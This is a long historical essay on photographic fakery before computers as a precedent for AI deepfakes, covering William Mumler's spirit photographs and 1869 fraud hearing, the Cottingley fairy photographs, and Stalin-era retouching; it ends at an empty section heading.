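# Photo fakery before computers as a precedent for AI deepfakes

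## William Mumler's spirit photographs and the 1869 fraud hearing

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), usually to show something that did not happen. Faked photographs are far older, and for most of their history forgers worked from a negative, a sheet of glass or, later, film that records a scene in the camera with light and dark reversed. To make a print, the photographer laid the negative on light-sensitive paper and let light through it. The paper darkened under the clear parts of the negative and stayed pale under the dark parts, so the light and dark areas of the print matched the scene. One negative could yield any number of prints. A forger could alter the negative, which changed every print made from it afterwards, or alter the image during printing, which left the negative unchanged.

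Before computers there were broadly three ways to fake a photograph. The first was retouching, which meant altering the negative or print by hand with a brush, pencil or scalpel. Nineteenth-century portrait firms employed large numbers of women to do this, mostly to soften wrinkles and reshape noses. The second was to combine images, either by recording two on one negative or print (a double exposure) or by assembling parts of several photographs into one picture (a composite). In 1857 George Washington Wilson cut out individual portraits of society figures, arranged them as a crowd and photographed the collage. His gallerist then had to field questions about when and where all these people had met. The third was to stage the scene and leave the photograph itself unaltered. Hippolyte Bayard, who felt cheated of the credit for inventing photography, posed as his own drowned corpse.

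These examples come from Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future*, which discusses them alongside deepfakes. The article draws on Peter Manseau, a curator at the National Museum of American History who wrote a book on the best-known case. Strochlic (2025) interviewed the art historian Michael Leja about the same case for *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*. Leja calls spirit photography "a precursor" to AI imagery.

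### Ghosts at ten dollars a sitting

William Mumler was a jewelry engraver in Boston who dabbled in photography. In 1861 or 1862 (accounts differ), he developed a self-portrait and found a young woman in it beside him. He showed it to a friend, possibly as a joke, and said the woman looked like a dead cousin. Boston had many followers of Spiritualism, a religious movement that had been growing since the late 1840s and held that the dead could communicate with the living. Spiritualist newspapers announced that someone had finally photographed a spirit, and Mumler went into business as a spirit photographer.

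The Civil War was leaving many families bereaved, and Mumler charged them as much as $10 for a portrait with a ghost in it, which Strochlic puts at more than $300 in today's money. An ordinary portrait cost a dollar according to Roos (2019), in *When a 19th-Century ‘Spirit Photographer’ Claimed to Capture Ghosts Through His Lens*, or only pennies according to the American Philosophical Society.

Mumler never guaranteed that a ghost would appear, or which one. In BackStory's radio interview *That's The Spirit*, Manseau agrees with the host that this was like whale watching, because disappointed customers who still believed came back and paid again. If the wrong spirit appeared, such as an old woman instead of a brother, Mumler helped the client think of someone else it might be. His wife Hannah or an assistant received the clients, and HistoryNet notes that clients often gave helpful information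 while chatting about the spirits they hoped to see.

Scott (2013), in *Phantoms and frauds*, has a good explanation for why people recognised their own dead in these smudges: most people in the mid-nineteenth century had never sat for a photograph, so a widow often had only her memory to check the ghost against. A face could pass if it was faint enough and the photographer had chosen it after a conversation that gave him useful details. Sometimes another person recognised the figure first. One man did not see his wife in the figure behind his chair until a well-known believer told him that it looked like her. He then swore to the likeness.

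Mumler was discredited in Boston when people recognised some of his ghosts as living people. *A Ghostly Image* (2011), a Library of Congress post, reports that a Spiritualist named Doctor Gardner identified several as living Bostonians. Roos tells of a man who recognised his own wife, who was in good health and had recently been Mumler's customer. These discoveries did not end his business at once. One woman had received a photograph showing the spirit of a brother she believed had been killed in the war, and when he came home, she blamed an evil spirit for the deception rather than Mumler. But fewer sitters came, and in 1868 the Mumlers moved to New York.

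### How to put a ghost on a plate

A transparent figure is easy to produce. A photographic plate gathers light throughout the exposure, so a person who stands in view for only part of it leaves a faint image, and the plate records the wall or chair behind them after they leave. An 1896 manual by Walter Woodbury, quoted by Connecticut College, describes the method. The photographer dresses someone in a white sheet, poses this "ghost" with the sitter, and makes part of the exposure. The ghost then leaves, and the photographer completes the exposure without moving anything else. The sitter looks solid in the finished picture, while the furniture shows through the ghost.

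A customer would have noticed a stranger posing in a sheet, but a photographer can briefly expose the plate to another figure, or to an old portrait, before the customer sits down. Both images then appear together in the developing bath. This could also happen by accident, because photographers reused their glass plates, and a badly cleaned one could keep traces of the old picture under the new one. The "cousin" probably came from a badly cleaned plate. Strochlic thinks she was Hannah Green, a photographer and medium who worked nearby and later became Hannah Mumler.

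Nobody has established how Mumler made the pictures he sold. Mark Osterman, a historian of photographic processes at the George Eastman Museum, believes that Mumler added the ghosts when he made the prints. On this theory, he let people inspect the sitter's negative, then slipped a second negative with a ghost on it underneath before printing. He would have chosen the ghost from a stock of figures to match the lost relative as closely as he could. This would explain why people who watched the camera noticed no trickery.

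It fits badly with two reports from Boston, though. J. W. Black, a veteran photographer, sat for Mumler and followed every step into the darkroom, where he saw a second shape appear on the glass behind his own outline. According to the history site Bunk, a young man named Weston, whom Black had sent to investigate, told his colleagues that he had a second form on the negative and had seen nothing unusual. If those reports are accurate, the ghost on those occasions was on the negative before anyone made a print. Manseau himself guesses that Mumler used sleight of hand to double-expose the plate. Mumler may have had several methods. He destroyed all his negatives, which were the best evidence, shortly before his death in 1884.

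### The case before Justice Dowling

In New York, Mumler worked from a gallery at 630 Broadway. P. V. Hickey, a science reporter for the *New York World*, bought a set of spirit photographs there, decided they were ordinary trickery and complained to the mayor, who assigned the city marshal, Joseph Tooker, to investigate. Tooker posed as a customer, paid $2 to Mumler's agent and $8 more when he received his pictures, and then had Mumler arrested. In *Appealing Subjects*, a column that reprints *New York Times* reports and part of an 1875 law treatise, Manson (2008) lists the charges as obtaining Tooker's ten dollars by false pretenses, habitually cheating the public, and stealing the money "by trick or device". Manson also writes that Hickey returned for a second sitting and received a photograph in which the spirit had Tooker's face. That would have been very strong evidence against Mumler,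 and it is strange that the photographers who later denounced the ruling did not emphasize it more.

Mumler's 1869 hearing was a preliminary examination, in which a magistrate hears witnesses and decides whether the evidence justifies sending the case to a grand jury. Most retellings call it a trial, and Roos wrongly gives it a jury. Mumler asked for an examination at his first appearance ("I demand an examination"), according to the excerpt from Manseau's book in Literary Hub's *The Man Who Dared Photograph the Dead*. The photographer Charles Hull, who followed the proceedings closely, called it a "preliminary investigation" in *New York Correspondence*, a letter that the *Philadelphia Photographer* printed that year, and regretted that the case had never come before a jury.

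The case lasted three weeks, from Mumler's first appearance on Monday 12 April 1869 to his discharge on Monday 3 May, so *Smithsonian* magazine's "more than a month" is too long. *The Mumler Mystery*, from the American Museum of Photography, counts seven days of testimony and argument. The first appearance was on a Monday, and the source notes in Manseau's *The Apparitionists* (2017) cite the *New York Herald* of Tuesday 13 April for the exchange with the judge, which gives the date of 12 April. Long reports of testimony were running by 22 April, when the *World* put "Ghosts in the Tombs" on its front page, according to a dealer's listing, Rare Newspapers' *Spirit photography fraud trial.... ghosts* (the Tombs was the jail that housed the court). Closing arguments and the ruling both came on 3 May. Manson dates them to "Monday, May 4", but the fourth was a Tuesday.

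The prosecution, under Elbridge Gerry, wanted to search Mumler's equipment, but Justice Dowling had refused an order to seize it when the complaint was lodged, so the prosecution had to show how such pictures could be faked. Photographers described nine methods, and some had made pictures this way themselves. Oscar Mason's cleverest device was a scrap of mica, a transparent mineral, carrying a small positive image of a figure. Mason fixed it to a stick with a pin point at the end and slipped it inside the camera while focusing, so that the lens projected the figure onto the sensitive plate along with the sitter. He took it out again when he removed the plate's cover. By Hull's account, Mason fooled half a dozen people, one of whom understood photography.

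The showman P. T. Barnum testified in the last days of April. He had exhibited Mumler's photographs in his museum as specimens of humbug and had written a chapter against them. He told the court that he had gone to the studio of the photographer Abraham Bogardus and asked for a spirit photograph with no humbug about it. He said he had examined the whole process and detected nothing, yet the finished portrait showed Abraham Lincoln hovering beside him. The defense then questioned Barnum about his own exhibits, including an elderly Black woman whom he had passed off as George Washington's nurse.

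Mumler also had respectable witnesses. John Edmonds, a Spiritualist and former judge of the New York Supreme Court, had paid for two sittings and was satisfied with them, though he would not swear that spirits had produced the figures. William Gurney, a photographer for twenty-eight years, had watched Mumler work and could not find the trick. Elmer Terry recognised a four-year-old boy who had died twenty years earlier.

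Mumler's lawyer, Townsend, pointed to his client's seven years in business without a complaint and said that the prosecution's experts would have hanged Galileo. Gerry answered that the law presumes supernatural events to be impossible, so anyone who attributed something to a ghost had to prove it.

Dowling let Mumler go. He said he might be "morally convinced" that there had been trick and deception, but as a magistrate he had to go by the evidence, and "the prosecution have failed to make out their complaint".

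### "Could be faked" and "was faked"

The photographers were furious, and Hull argued their case well in his letter. Barnum and Mason's subjects had known that a trick was coming and had watched for it from the cleaning of the glass to the developing of the negative, yet they had still missed it. Gurney's failure to catch Mumler was therefore no evidence that the photographs were genuine, and a grieving widow's failure counted for even less. Hull also compared the ruling to freeing a murder suspect because nobody can say whether he fired from behind a fence or a tree. The prosecution needed only probable cause to hold Mumler for the grand jury.

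That rebuts the defense's best witnesses, but it does not prove Mumler guilty. According to Manseau, each expert who explained how he would make a ghost had to admit that he had not seen Mumler do so. Having nine possible methods weakened the case in one respect, because the prosecutor could not say what Mumler had done. Gerry answered that he did not need to identify a method, because spirits cannot sit for portraits and so some trick must be involved. Most people today would readily accept that argument. In 1869, a generation after the telegraph, accepting it meant that a magistrate had to rule on what photography could not do, when several million Americans believed otherwise. Mumler's lawyer also maintained that his client had never claimed to know what power produced the figures, which made it harder to show that he had lied, although Tooker swore that Mumler had denied any trick.

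The pictures themselves provided better evidence. According to the American Museum of Photography, the prosecution showed that the same "spirit" appeared in photographs from Boston and New York, and that this spirit was a living person. Writing after the ruling, Hull examined a print of a woman standing behind a seated man for signs of alteration, a practice now called image forensics. The shadow fell on the opposite side of her face from his. Her hand held a bouquet in front of him, but her upper arm hung straight down, which it would not do if she were reaching around him. Hull concluded that the figure came "from some old picture". Mumler's supporters explained the lighting by saying that spirits were self-luminous, and Hull replied that they should then have had no shadows at all.

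This kind of argument concerns one particular picture, so it fills much of the gap left by Barnum's portrait. Dowling may have given too little weight to the living ghost. Still, his own refusal to have the apparatus seized kept the prosecution from looking for the one thing he said was missing.

### Mourners and their money

The clearest harm was to people who paid ten dollars for a picture of their dead child and got a blurred portrait of a stranger. Manseau does not doubt that Mumler was a fraud, but he thinks the comfort customers received also matters. Alvin Adams, whose express company shipped the bodies of soldiers home, felt guilty about profiting from them. Mumler gave him a picture of a young man whom Adams took for one of the dead soldiers, and it seems to have brought him some relief. Manseau thinks that many sitters took the photographs "seriously, but not literally", in *Smithsonian*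 magazine's paraphrase, and that comfort was enough for them.

Judge Edmonds's testimony fits that description, but Terry's does not. He paid in advance because someone had told him he would get a picture of a deceased friend. The case of Moses Dow, a magazine editor who went to Mumler under a false name around 1871, does not fit either. According to an account that the American Museum of Photography quotes, Dow enlarged the little face under a microscope, saw "the perfect picture of my friend", and only then told Mumler who he was. For people like Terry and Dow, the comfort depended on the lie, so it is hard to count it in Mumler's favor.

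Mumler's most famous sitter, Mary Todd Lincoln, also came after the hearing. Roos dates her portrait, in which her murdered husband rests his hands on her shoulders, to 1870. *The Strange Case of William Mumler, Spirit Photographer* (Kaplan, 2009) follows Mumler's memoir, in which she came to the Boston studio in 1872, veiled and calling herself Mrs. Lindall. Connecticut College narrows this to February. Kaplan also identifies a second ghost in the picture as her son Thaddeus, who died in July 1871. If that is right, the portrait can't date from 1870, so 1872 is the best date. The story of the disguise, however, rests on the word of Mumler, who had good reason to insist that he hadn't known who she was. Barnum's joke portrait with Lincoln was by then about three years old. It is uncertain whether Mary Lincoln believed in her own portrait. Manseau told Roos that nobody could convince her that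 her husband was not still by her side, while *Smithsonian* magazine, which also interviewed Manseau, says it is unclear whether she believed.

Mumler never recovered from the $3,000 cost of his defense, and he ended his career as an inventor of printing processes.

### What viewers expected of a photograph

Scientists and photographers sided with the *New York World*, whose reporter had brought the complaint. By Strochlic's account, they wanted to keep frauds from eroding the public's belief in the camera. That aim assumes that people had trusted photographs until then, but historians disagree about whether they had. Manseau told *Smithsonian* magazine that in photography's early decades "there was no understanding that an image should be objective". Leja, however, told Strochlic that people who saw Civil War photographs in New York galleries took them as truth, and that Mumler "was key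 in introducing the possibility of fraudulence" into how they thought about the medium.

Each view has some evidence. Customers of portrait studios expected retouching and asked for it, which supports Manseau. But the people who asked Wilson's gallerist where the crowd had gathered clearly believed there had been one. Perhaps viewers accepted retouching such as a smaller nose, but assumed that whoever appeared in a photograph had been in front of the camera. Mumler's business depended on that assumption. A sitter who thought of photographs as pictures like any other would have had little reason to prefer his ghosts to a drawing, and Spiritualists valued them because a machine had made them.

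Leja probably puts the arrival of suspicion too late, at least among professionals. The *American Journal of Photography* had greeted Mumler's early work with jokes about spirits who wore earthly fashions and smirked for the camera. The hearing led newspapers to spend three weeks explaining to general readers how to fake a photograph, decades before they adopted rules against printing faked ones. Some photographers later felt that the prosecution had damaged their trade more than Mumler had.

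In 1875 a Paris court tried another spirit photographer, Édouard Buguet. This court had the evidence that Dowling had lacked, because Buguet confessed and demonstrated his methods. He went to prison for a year, but his followers went on believing in the photographs, as Arthur Conan Doyle would in the 1920s.

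## The Cottingley fairy photographs, 1917 to 1983

Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes and the most famous advocate of Spiritualism, also defended five photographs of fairies that two cousins, Elsie Wright and Frances Griffiths, took in the Yorkshire village of Cottingley. At least four of them were staged with paper figures in front of the camera, whereas Mumler's ghosts probably came from a trick with plates or prints.

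### Paper figures on hatpins

In 1917 Frances and her mother, newly arrived from South Africa, were living with the Wrights while her father was at the war. According to *The Cottingley Fairies*, a Google Arts & Culture online exhibition by the literary scholar Merrick Burrow, the pictures came about after Frances was scolded for getting her shoes wet in the beck, the stream behind the house, and said she went there to see fairies. Elsie backed her up and offered to prove it if her own father would lend them his camera.

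Frances owned *Princess Mary's Gift Book*, a 1914 anthology (1915 in some accounts) with drawings of dancing fairies. Elsie copied the figures, gave them wings and cut them out, and the girls stood them up with hatpins, according to the National Science and Media Museum's *The story of the Cottingley Fairies*. Arthur Wright had put a single plate in the camera, and the girls were back within the hour. When he developed it, he saw Frances gazing past four fairies at the lens. He asked his daughter what the "bits of paper" were, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Cottingley Fairies*. After Frances photographed Elsie with a winged gnome in September, Wright stopped lending them the camera.

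Accounts disagree about the girls' ages. Ferguson (2024), in *Power at play in paranormal history*, says Elsie was born on 19 July 1901 and Frances on 4 September 1907. By those dates, Frances was nine in July 1917 and Elsie was fifteen or sixteen, depending on the day. When they took the last three pictures, in late August 1920, Elsie was nineteen and Frances almost thirteen.

### Snelling's certainty and Kodak's caution

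The pictures stayed in the family until Elsie's mother mentioned them after a talk on fairies at the Theosophical Society in Bradford. Theosophists believed that humanity was evolving spiritually, and some expected people to begin seeing fairies. Prints reached Edward Gardner, a member of the society's executive committee. He borrowed the negatives and took them to Harrow to show Harold Snelling, a photographer with thirty years' experience.

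Snelling said both negatives were genuine single exposures taken in the open air. *The Coming of the Fairies* (Doyle, 1922) prints his statement, which also reports "no trace whatever of studio work involving card or paper models". Doyle had heard of the pictures in May 1920, while collecting material for an article on fairies, and he took the negatives to Kodak. Two experts there found no sign of superimposed images or any other trick, but they said they could produce such pictures by natural means and refused to vouch for the negatives. The Illingworth company said much the same. Another firm said the background was theatrical scenery.

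Gardner visited Cottingley in July and found the waterfall, the bank and the toadstools as they appeared in the photographs. Someone had suggested that the hand in the gnome picture was too long to be Elsie's, but her hand really was that long. Bad guesses like this helped the believers, because Gardner could refute them on the spot and feel that he had tested the pictures. The novelist Maurice Hewlett compared him to a priest who hears that the Virgin Mary has eaten a peach in an orchard, finds a peach stone there and takes it as proof.

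Doyle's article appeared in the *Strand Magazine* in December 1920, with false names for the girls, and the issue sold out within days.

The usual explanation for the experts' failure is that they looked for an altered plate when the scene itself was staged. Trinity College's *Fake News* says that Gardner took the lack of retouching as proof and dismissed the possibility of an unaltered photograph of a faked scene. This explanation fits Kodak's part in the affair well, because its experts correctly said that nobody had doctored the plates and warned that this did not prove the fairies were real.

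It does not fit Snelling, because Gardner had asked him specifically about cardboard figures. Snelling ruled them out because he thought the fairies had moved during the exposure. If he did see some blur, it could have come from a paper figure trembling on its pin in a breeze.

Other evidence suggested that the photographs were fake. A friend whom Doyle calls Mr Lancaster noted that the waterfall was blurred enough for an exposure of at least a second, yet the dancing fairies were sharp. Lancaster also said that he had often seen fairies himself, and he passed on his spirit guide's opinion of the photograph. Gardner replied that the waterfall was blurred because it was twenty feet behind Frances and out of focus. An artist named May Bowley noticed that the figures looked flat and had no shadows, but she assumed that real fairies looked that way. When photographers objected that the shadows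 were wrong, Doyle answered that fairies gave off a faint light of their own, much as Mumler's supporters had said of his ghosts.

### "Two children of the artisan class"

The physicist Oliver Lodge, a fellow psychical researcher, suspected that someone had superimposed a troupe of Californian dancers on an English landscape. Doyle replied that the pictures came from "two children of the artisan class", who he thought could never have managed such a trick. This was a reasonable reply to Lodge, since two beginners would have struggled to make a composite good enough to get past Kodak. But Doyle wrongly took it to rule out every kind of fake. Staging the scene required someone who could draw and use scissors, and the camera was simple.

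Doyle considered whether the fairies were cut-outs. He wrote that Elsie would have had to make and hide many beautiful figures without her parents' knowledge: "Surely this is a large order!" But she had already worked for a Bradford photographer, running errands and touching out blemishes, and had drawn designs for a jeweler. Doyle knew she could draw and admitted that this called for caution, but he relied on Gardner, who had set her a drawing test and found her fairies "entirely uninspired".

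Gardner was a poor judge. Losure (2013) recounts in *Sir Arthur and the Fairies* that he had been writing to Elsie's mother to beg for more photographs and had told her that he knew fairies existed. Elsie also had good reason to draw badly that day. Ferguson argues that Gardner and Doyle played down her skill and her age because their case required innocent children. That seems right about the effect, but Doyle seems to have misjudged the evidence against him rather than hidden it, since his book prints much of it at length.

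Doyle also warned readers that a trickster's ability to imitate an effect does not prove the original was a trick. He was right, and the photographers at Mumler's hearing had faced the same difficulty. But his point leaves open how likely each explanation was to begin with. Hewlett asked which was harder to believe, a faked photograph or winged beings eighteen inches high.

Ferguson points out that Doyle announced his belief in Spiritualism in 1916, before his son and brother died, although many writers put his credulity down to grief. Doyle also had a more practical motive, since he told Gardner that once people accepted that fairies existed, they would accept other psychic phenomena more readily.

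### Marked plates and improved copies

To get more pictures, Gardner gave each girl a new camera and supplied plates that Illingworth had secretly marked. He told them not to feel responsible for producing anything, but Frances remembered her aunt pressing them to give the men value for money. Elsie prepared two more cut-outs, one for each girl. They photographed these on 26 August 1920 and took a fifth picture, of misty shapes in the grass, two days later. The marks showed that the girls had used Gardner's plates. Gardner and Doyle spoke of 24 plates, but Geoffrey Crawley, who investigated the case sixty years later, found letters showing that Gardner had sent 72.

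Snelling had made new negatives for printing. Gardner said these were only "intensified" copies, which kept the originals safe. According to Ferguson, Crawley showed that Snelling had retouched the first picture considerably before the *Strand* printed it. The magazine's readers therefore saw a retouched copy beside Snelling's assurance that the originals were "straight untouched pictures".

The improvements made the fairies easier to see, which mattered because the gnome plate was badly underexposed, but it is doubtful that they made the fairies more convincing. British Heritage's *The Adventure of the Cottingley Fairies* judges the original images "far less obviously faked" than the enhanced ones, and a figure's edges are harder to see when it is faint. The enhanced copies probably did more to draw attention to the pictures than to persuade people that they were real.

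Snelling's new negatives may also have spoiled a test of the photographs. At a lecture in Wakefield, a skeptical lantern operator projected one of the pictures onto a huge sheet, saw no trace of scissors and was convinced. Gardner's slides seem to have been made from those negatives, so the operator was probably looking for scissor marks on an image that a professional had already cleaned up.

Snelling also made money from the pictures, though he had given his opinion before prints went on sale in January 1921. He received a third of the price of each larger print, Doyle and Gardner split the rest, and the Wrights took nothing.

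### Who exposed the fake?

People suggested the correct explanation almost at once. Warlow, in *Cottingley's Scientific Fairies and Enchanting Technology*, found from the surviving letters that a sixteen-year-old had written to Gardner in 1920 to suggest cardboard cut-outs. Major John Hall-Edwards, an X-ray pioneer, proposed in the *Birmingham Weekly Post* that someone had placed cut-out figures close to Frances. Hewlett observed that the fairies held the poses that artists give to dancers, which snapshots of moving people never catch. None of them could prove that the girls had faked the photographs. The *Westminster Gazette* sent a reporter to settle the question, and he admitted that he had failed, although everyone he asked told him that the story was untrue.

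In 1978 James Randi, a magician who campaigned against paranormal claims, reported that computer enhancement had revealed strings holding the fairies up. If the women's later account is correct, he was right that the photographs were faked but wrong about the strings, because the figures stood on hatpins. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Cottingley Fairies* says that the tip of one is visible in the gnome picture. In a later article, Skeptic's *Fairies, Frauds, & Fuss*, Randi describes posed paper cut-outs and does not mention strings. The people using the computer had apparently read too much into faint marks, as Snelling had when he said the fairies moved.

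The Museum of Hoaxes also credits Randi with pointing out that the fairies resembled the drawings in the gift book, which was much better evidence. Doyle had suggested that the fairies might look conventional because people had always seen fairies and the convention was accurate. That hardly explains why these fairies resembled particular drawings in a book that Frances owned.

Crawley, the editor of the *British Journal of Photography*, began his long series on the case in December 1982. He studied the cameras, letters and prints, and concluded that the cameras could not have taken pictures as sharp as the published ones. This established that the public had seen altered copies, but not that the fairies were paper, since Snelling could have retouched a photograph of anything.

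Amateur Photographer's *Cottingley Fairies photography hoax source disputed* credits Crawley with disproving the pictures "once and for all", but also reports a rival claim from Stewart Sanderson, a former president of the Folklore Society. Sanderson, in an address published in 1973, had pointed to Elsie's artistic talent and darkroom experience.

In the same December that Crawley's series appeared, the writer Joe Cooper published Frances's account of the cut-outs in *The Unexplained* without her permission. Elsie wrote to Crawley on 17 February 1983 to explain how she had made the pictures, and The Victorian Web cites an 18 March *Times* report of the confession. The evidence for the hatpins, the motive and who did what comes mainly from the two women's own accounts.

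Elsie and Frances never agreed about the fifth picture, which Snelling had called utterly beyond faking. Elsie said it was a fake like the others. Frances accepted that the first four were fakes but insisted until her death that the fifth showed real fairies. Both claimed to have taken it. In Losure's version, the girls thought at the time that they had photographed a bird's nest and some rainwater. Crawley suggested that the picture was an accidental double exposure of cut-outs in the grass. This is conjecture, but it is the most plausible account because it explains the transparent figures and allows both women to have been sincere.

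### The cost of the joke

Journalists mocked Doyle, and one called him "hopelessly crazy". A 1926 *Punch* cartoon showed him with his head in a cloud, chained to Sherlock Holmes. It is hard to say how much of this ridicule was due to the fairies, because newspapers were already mocking his Spiritualism. Critics of psychical research still bring up the case, although *Psi Encyclopedia* says that researchers in the field never gave it credence.

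Elsie lost her job at a Christmas card factory, partly because reporters kept calling, and according to Crawley the affair shook her confidence in her art. She later mended cloth in an American mill while Gardner toured the country's universities telling the story of the fairies. Trinity College's *In Too Deep* quotes Frances as telling *The Times*, "I hated those photographs and cringed every time I saw them."

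Elsie said they had kept silent out of pity for Doyle, and they had agreed to wait until he and Gardner were dead. Pity cannot be the whole reason, because she tried to sell the secret through Sotheby's in 1972 and, after it turned her down, did not confess publicly for another decade. Ferguson objects to calling the affair a hoax. That objection is fair for 1917, when the girls were teasing their parents. But in 1920 they made new fairies for Gardner knowing that he believed them, though it would have been hard to refuse.

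### The comparison with deepfakes

On 3 March 2026 *The Long View*, a BBC Radio 4 series that pairs current issues with historical precedents, compared the Cottingley pictures with deepfakes. According to the programme description in the University of Huddersfield's *Deep Fakes* (2026), people shared about 500,000 deepfakes online in 2023, and by 2025 the figure had reached eight million. Burrow, who took part, stressed that Doyle's fame had turned a family prank into a worldwide sensation. He likened this to the way deepfakes grew from novelty filters into fuel for conspiracy theories, according to the University of Huddersfield's *Dr Merrick Burrow discusses Cottingley Fairies hoax on Radio 4*.

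The point about Doyle's fame is well supported, since the pictures had sat in a drawer or passed among friends for almost three years before he and Gardner took them up. The technical likeness is weaker, because a deepfake is a false recording, while the original 1917 plates accurately recorded paper cutouts.

That difference matters for provenance records, which document where a picture came from and how people have changed it. The marked plates of 1920 were an early attempt at such a record. Some cameras can now attach a digitally signed record to each picture, which lets software detect later changes. This would have exposed Snelling's retouching, because his copies would not have matched the originals. It would also have correctly certified the girls' own photographs as unaltered.

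Hall-Edwards had suggested a second method, pasting fairies onto a print and photographing the result, which would raise the same problem. A forger today could photograph an AI image on a screen with a certifying camera and get a valid record of that photograph. A camera that also measured distance might reveal the flat screen, but it would be less help at Cottingley, where the fairy figures were physically present a few feet from the lens.

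## Political fakes: Stalin's retouchers and the 1950 Tydings composite

Mumler and the Cottingley cousins had to convince people who were free to call them frauds. Under Joseph Stalin, who ruled until his death in 1953, the Soviet state itself altered photographs, and a citizen could be sent to a labor camp for keeping a forbidden picture.

### The commissar at the canal

In April 1937 Stalin walked along the new Moscow-Volga Canal with Kliment Voroshilov, Vyacheslav Molotov and, at the right-hand end of the row, Nikolai Yezhov. Yezhov ran the secret police, the NKVD, and was directing the Great Purge. In the student journal article *Unpersons and Untruth*, Finnigan (2025) cites estimates that the NKVD arrested about 1,575,000 people in those years and executed at least 681,692. Yezhov then fell from favor. The police arrested him in 1939 and he was executed in February 1940, according to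 the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Commissar Vanishes*.

In the altered picture, the canal fills the place where Yezhov stood. This version appeared in the book *Stalin*, published in Moscow in 1940. The reproduction measured 5 by 7.5 centimeters, according to The Met's catalog entry, *Kliment Voroshilov, Vyacheslav Molotov, and Joseph Stalin on the Moscow-Volga Canal, Moscow*. Most accounts place the retouching after Yezhov's execution. The book's date allows that, but he had been under arrest since 1939, so the retoucher may have started before the execution.

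The retoucher continued the water and the railing across the gap where Yezhov had been. Cropping would have removed him too, but it would have left Stalin at the very edge of the frame. Retouchers usually did such work with an airbrush, which sprays a fine mist of paint onto a print. The retoucher matched the grays of the background, redrew hard edges with a brush or scalpel, and photographed the painted print to get a new negative. Printing the result very small hid any remaining brushwork. Finnigan thinks that without the original it would be hard to believe Yezhov had ever been there. NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia* notes that Yezhov had also been commissar of water transport.

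Some sources name the wrong canal. New Zealand Geographic's *Time machine* puts the men beside the White Sea Canal, and Wikimedia Commons' *Nikolai Yezhov with Stalin and Molotov along the Volga–Don Canal* names a waterway that did not open until 1952. A newsreel that Net-Film lists as *USSR leaders at the construction of the Moscow Canal* shows Yezhov, Stalin and Molotov inspecting a lock on the Moscow Canal in 1937, which supports the usual caption. The White Sea version may come from confusion with a painting of Stalin at that canal, in which someone painted a jacket hanging on a railing over Yezhov's predecessor, Genrikh Yagoda.

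### Scissors, airbrush and ink

The British designer and collector David King named his book *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997) after the canal pictures. According to Index on Censorship's *The Commissar Vanishes* (2017), King began collecting after he found no pictures in Moscow's photographic files of Leon Trotsky, a leader of the 1917 revolution whom Stalin had exiled.

One of King's best examples is a group portrait taken in Leningrad. The original shows Nikolai Antipov, Stalin, Sergei Kirov, Nikolai Shvernik and an unidentified man. An early copy cropped out the unidentified man. A Soviet history textbook cropped out Antipov, who had by then been killed in the purge. (Finnigan dates the book to 1940, while The Met's *Josef Stalin, Sergey Kirov, and Nikolay Shvenrik* dates it to 1948.) For a 1949 biography of Stalin, a retoucher airbrushed out Shvernik as well, leaving blurry shadows behind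 Kirov.

Shvernik stayed loyal, kept his career and died of old age in 1970, although popular retellings of the series explain that each man vanished as he lost favor. Finnigan suggests that editors removed Shvernik so that Stalin and Kirov, a murdered Soviet hero, would look like close allies. The oil painting of Stalin alone that ends the series in these retellings can't have been the last step, because its painter, Isaak Brodsky, died in 1939, ten years before the biography came out.

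Another group portrait, taken at a party conference in 1925, shows ten men, but the version published in 1939 shows only four. The retoucher moved the remaining men closer together and corrected their shadows. One of them, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, had quarreled with Stalin and died of a gunshot wound in 1937. The state had announced a heart attack and presented him as a hero, so he had to stay in the picture. Retouchers evidently followed a man's official status, whatever Stalin privately thought of him.

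The historian Robert Conquest gives a comic later example in a review of King's book for the Hoover Institution. In 1964 the party was preparing to clear the name of Faizulla Khodzhayev, an Uzbek leader shot in 1938. The editors of a local party history needed an old photograph that showed him in the front row. Leaving him out might soon look foolish, but including him would anticipate the party's decision, so they printed the photograph with a large beard added to his face, though he had never worn one.

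### Why was the work so often crude?

Many alterations were much less skillfully done than the one in the canal picture. In a later version of a 1919 photograph of Lenin in Red Square, a blurry patch replaces Trotsky and another fallen leader, Lev Kamenev. The novelist Tatyana Tolstaya, reviewing King's book in The New York Review of Books, examined its plates with a magnifying glass and found a stray shoulder on one man's neck and a knee emerging from somebody else's clothes. In one pair of photographs, taken perhaps thirty seconds apart, a man's collar is white with snow in the first and completely black in the second, because the retoucher had erased the person beside him and forgotten to paint the snow back.

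King wondered whether the Stalinists had left such traces on purpose, as "a fearful and ominous warning", or whether a retoucher might have left them as a reminder that the victims could return. *The Commissar Vanishes*, another review, in Revolutionary History, attributed them to incompetence. That is more likely, given King's own account of how the system worked. He found altered pictures from so many places that he doubted any central office had produced them. He thought officials had quiet conversations with editors at individual publishing houses. The quality of the retouching would then have depended on the skill and hurry of whoever did it. A policy of leaving warnings is also hard to reconcile with the canal picture, where somebody took great pains to leave no trace.

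The art historian Leah Dickerman, whom Finnigan quotes, saw in these pictures an "anxiety about presence". On this reading, the mere presence of a denounced person's face was dangerous, so removing it mattered more than replacing it with something convincing. This helps explain both the airbrushing and the black smears that ordinary citizens left, but it explains the smears better.

Citizens had good reason to ink out portraits of enemies of the state. Keeping one could bring up to ten years in prison under Article 58.10 of the criminal code, by Finnigan's account. Tearing out the page was also risky, because official albums of Soviet leaders had portraits on both sides of each sheet, and damaging the portrait of a leader who was still in favor was a graver offense. So people scratched or inked out only the one face. The David King Collection has more than 260 such defaced portraits. Some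 of the defacement was hardly voluntary. The writer Anatoly Kuznetsov remembered a class in which pupils had to tear the portrait of Pavel Postyshev out of their textbooks because he had "turned out to be an enemy of the people".

The artist Alexander Rodchenko blacked out party workers in his own copy of a book he had designed about Uzbekistan. Families altered private photographs more gently. The historian Denis Skopin studied 57 defaced group pictures. *A Historian of Photographic Defacement in the USSR Faces His Own Erasure* (2023), a History News Network review of his study, notes that relatives sometimes painted a curtain over the missing person or changed a uniform into ordinary clothes. Skopin thinks people kept the damaged pictures because they were too precious to throw away. The reviewer adds that a scratched-out face could also prove the owner's loyalty if the police came.

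### Comparing the versions

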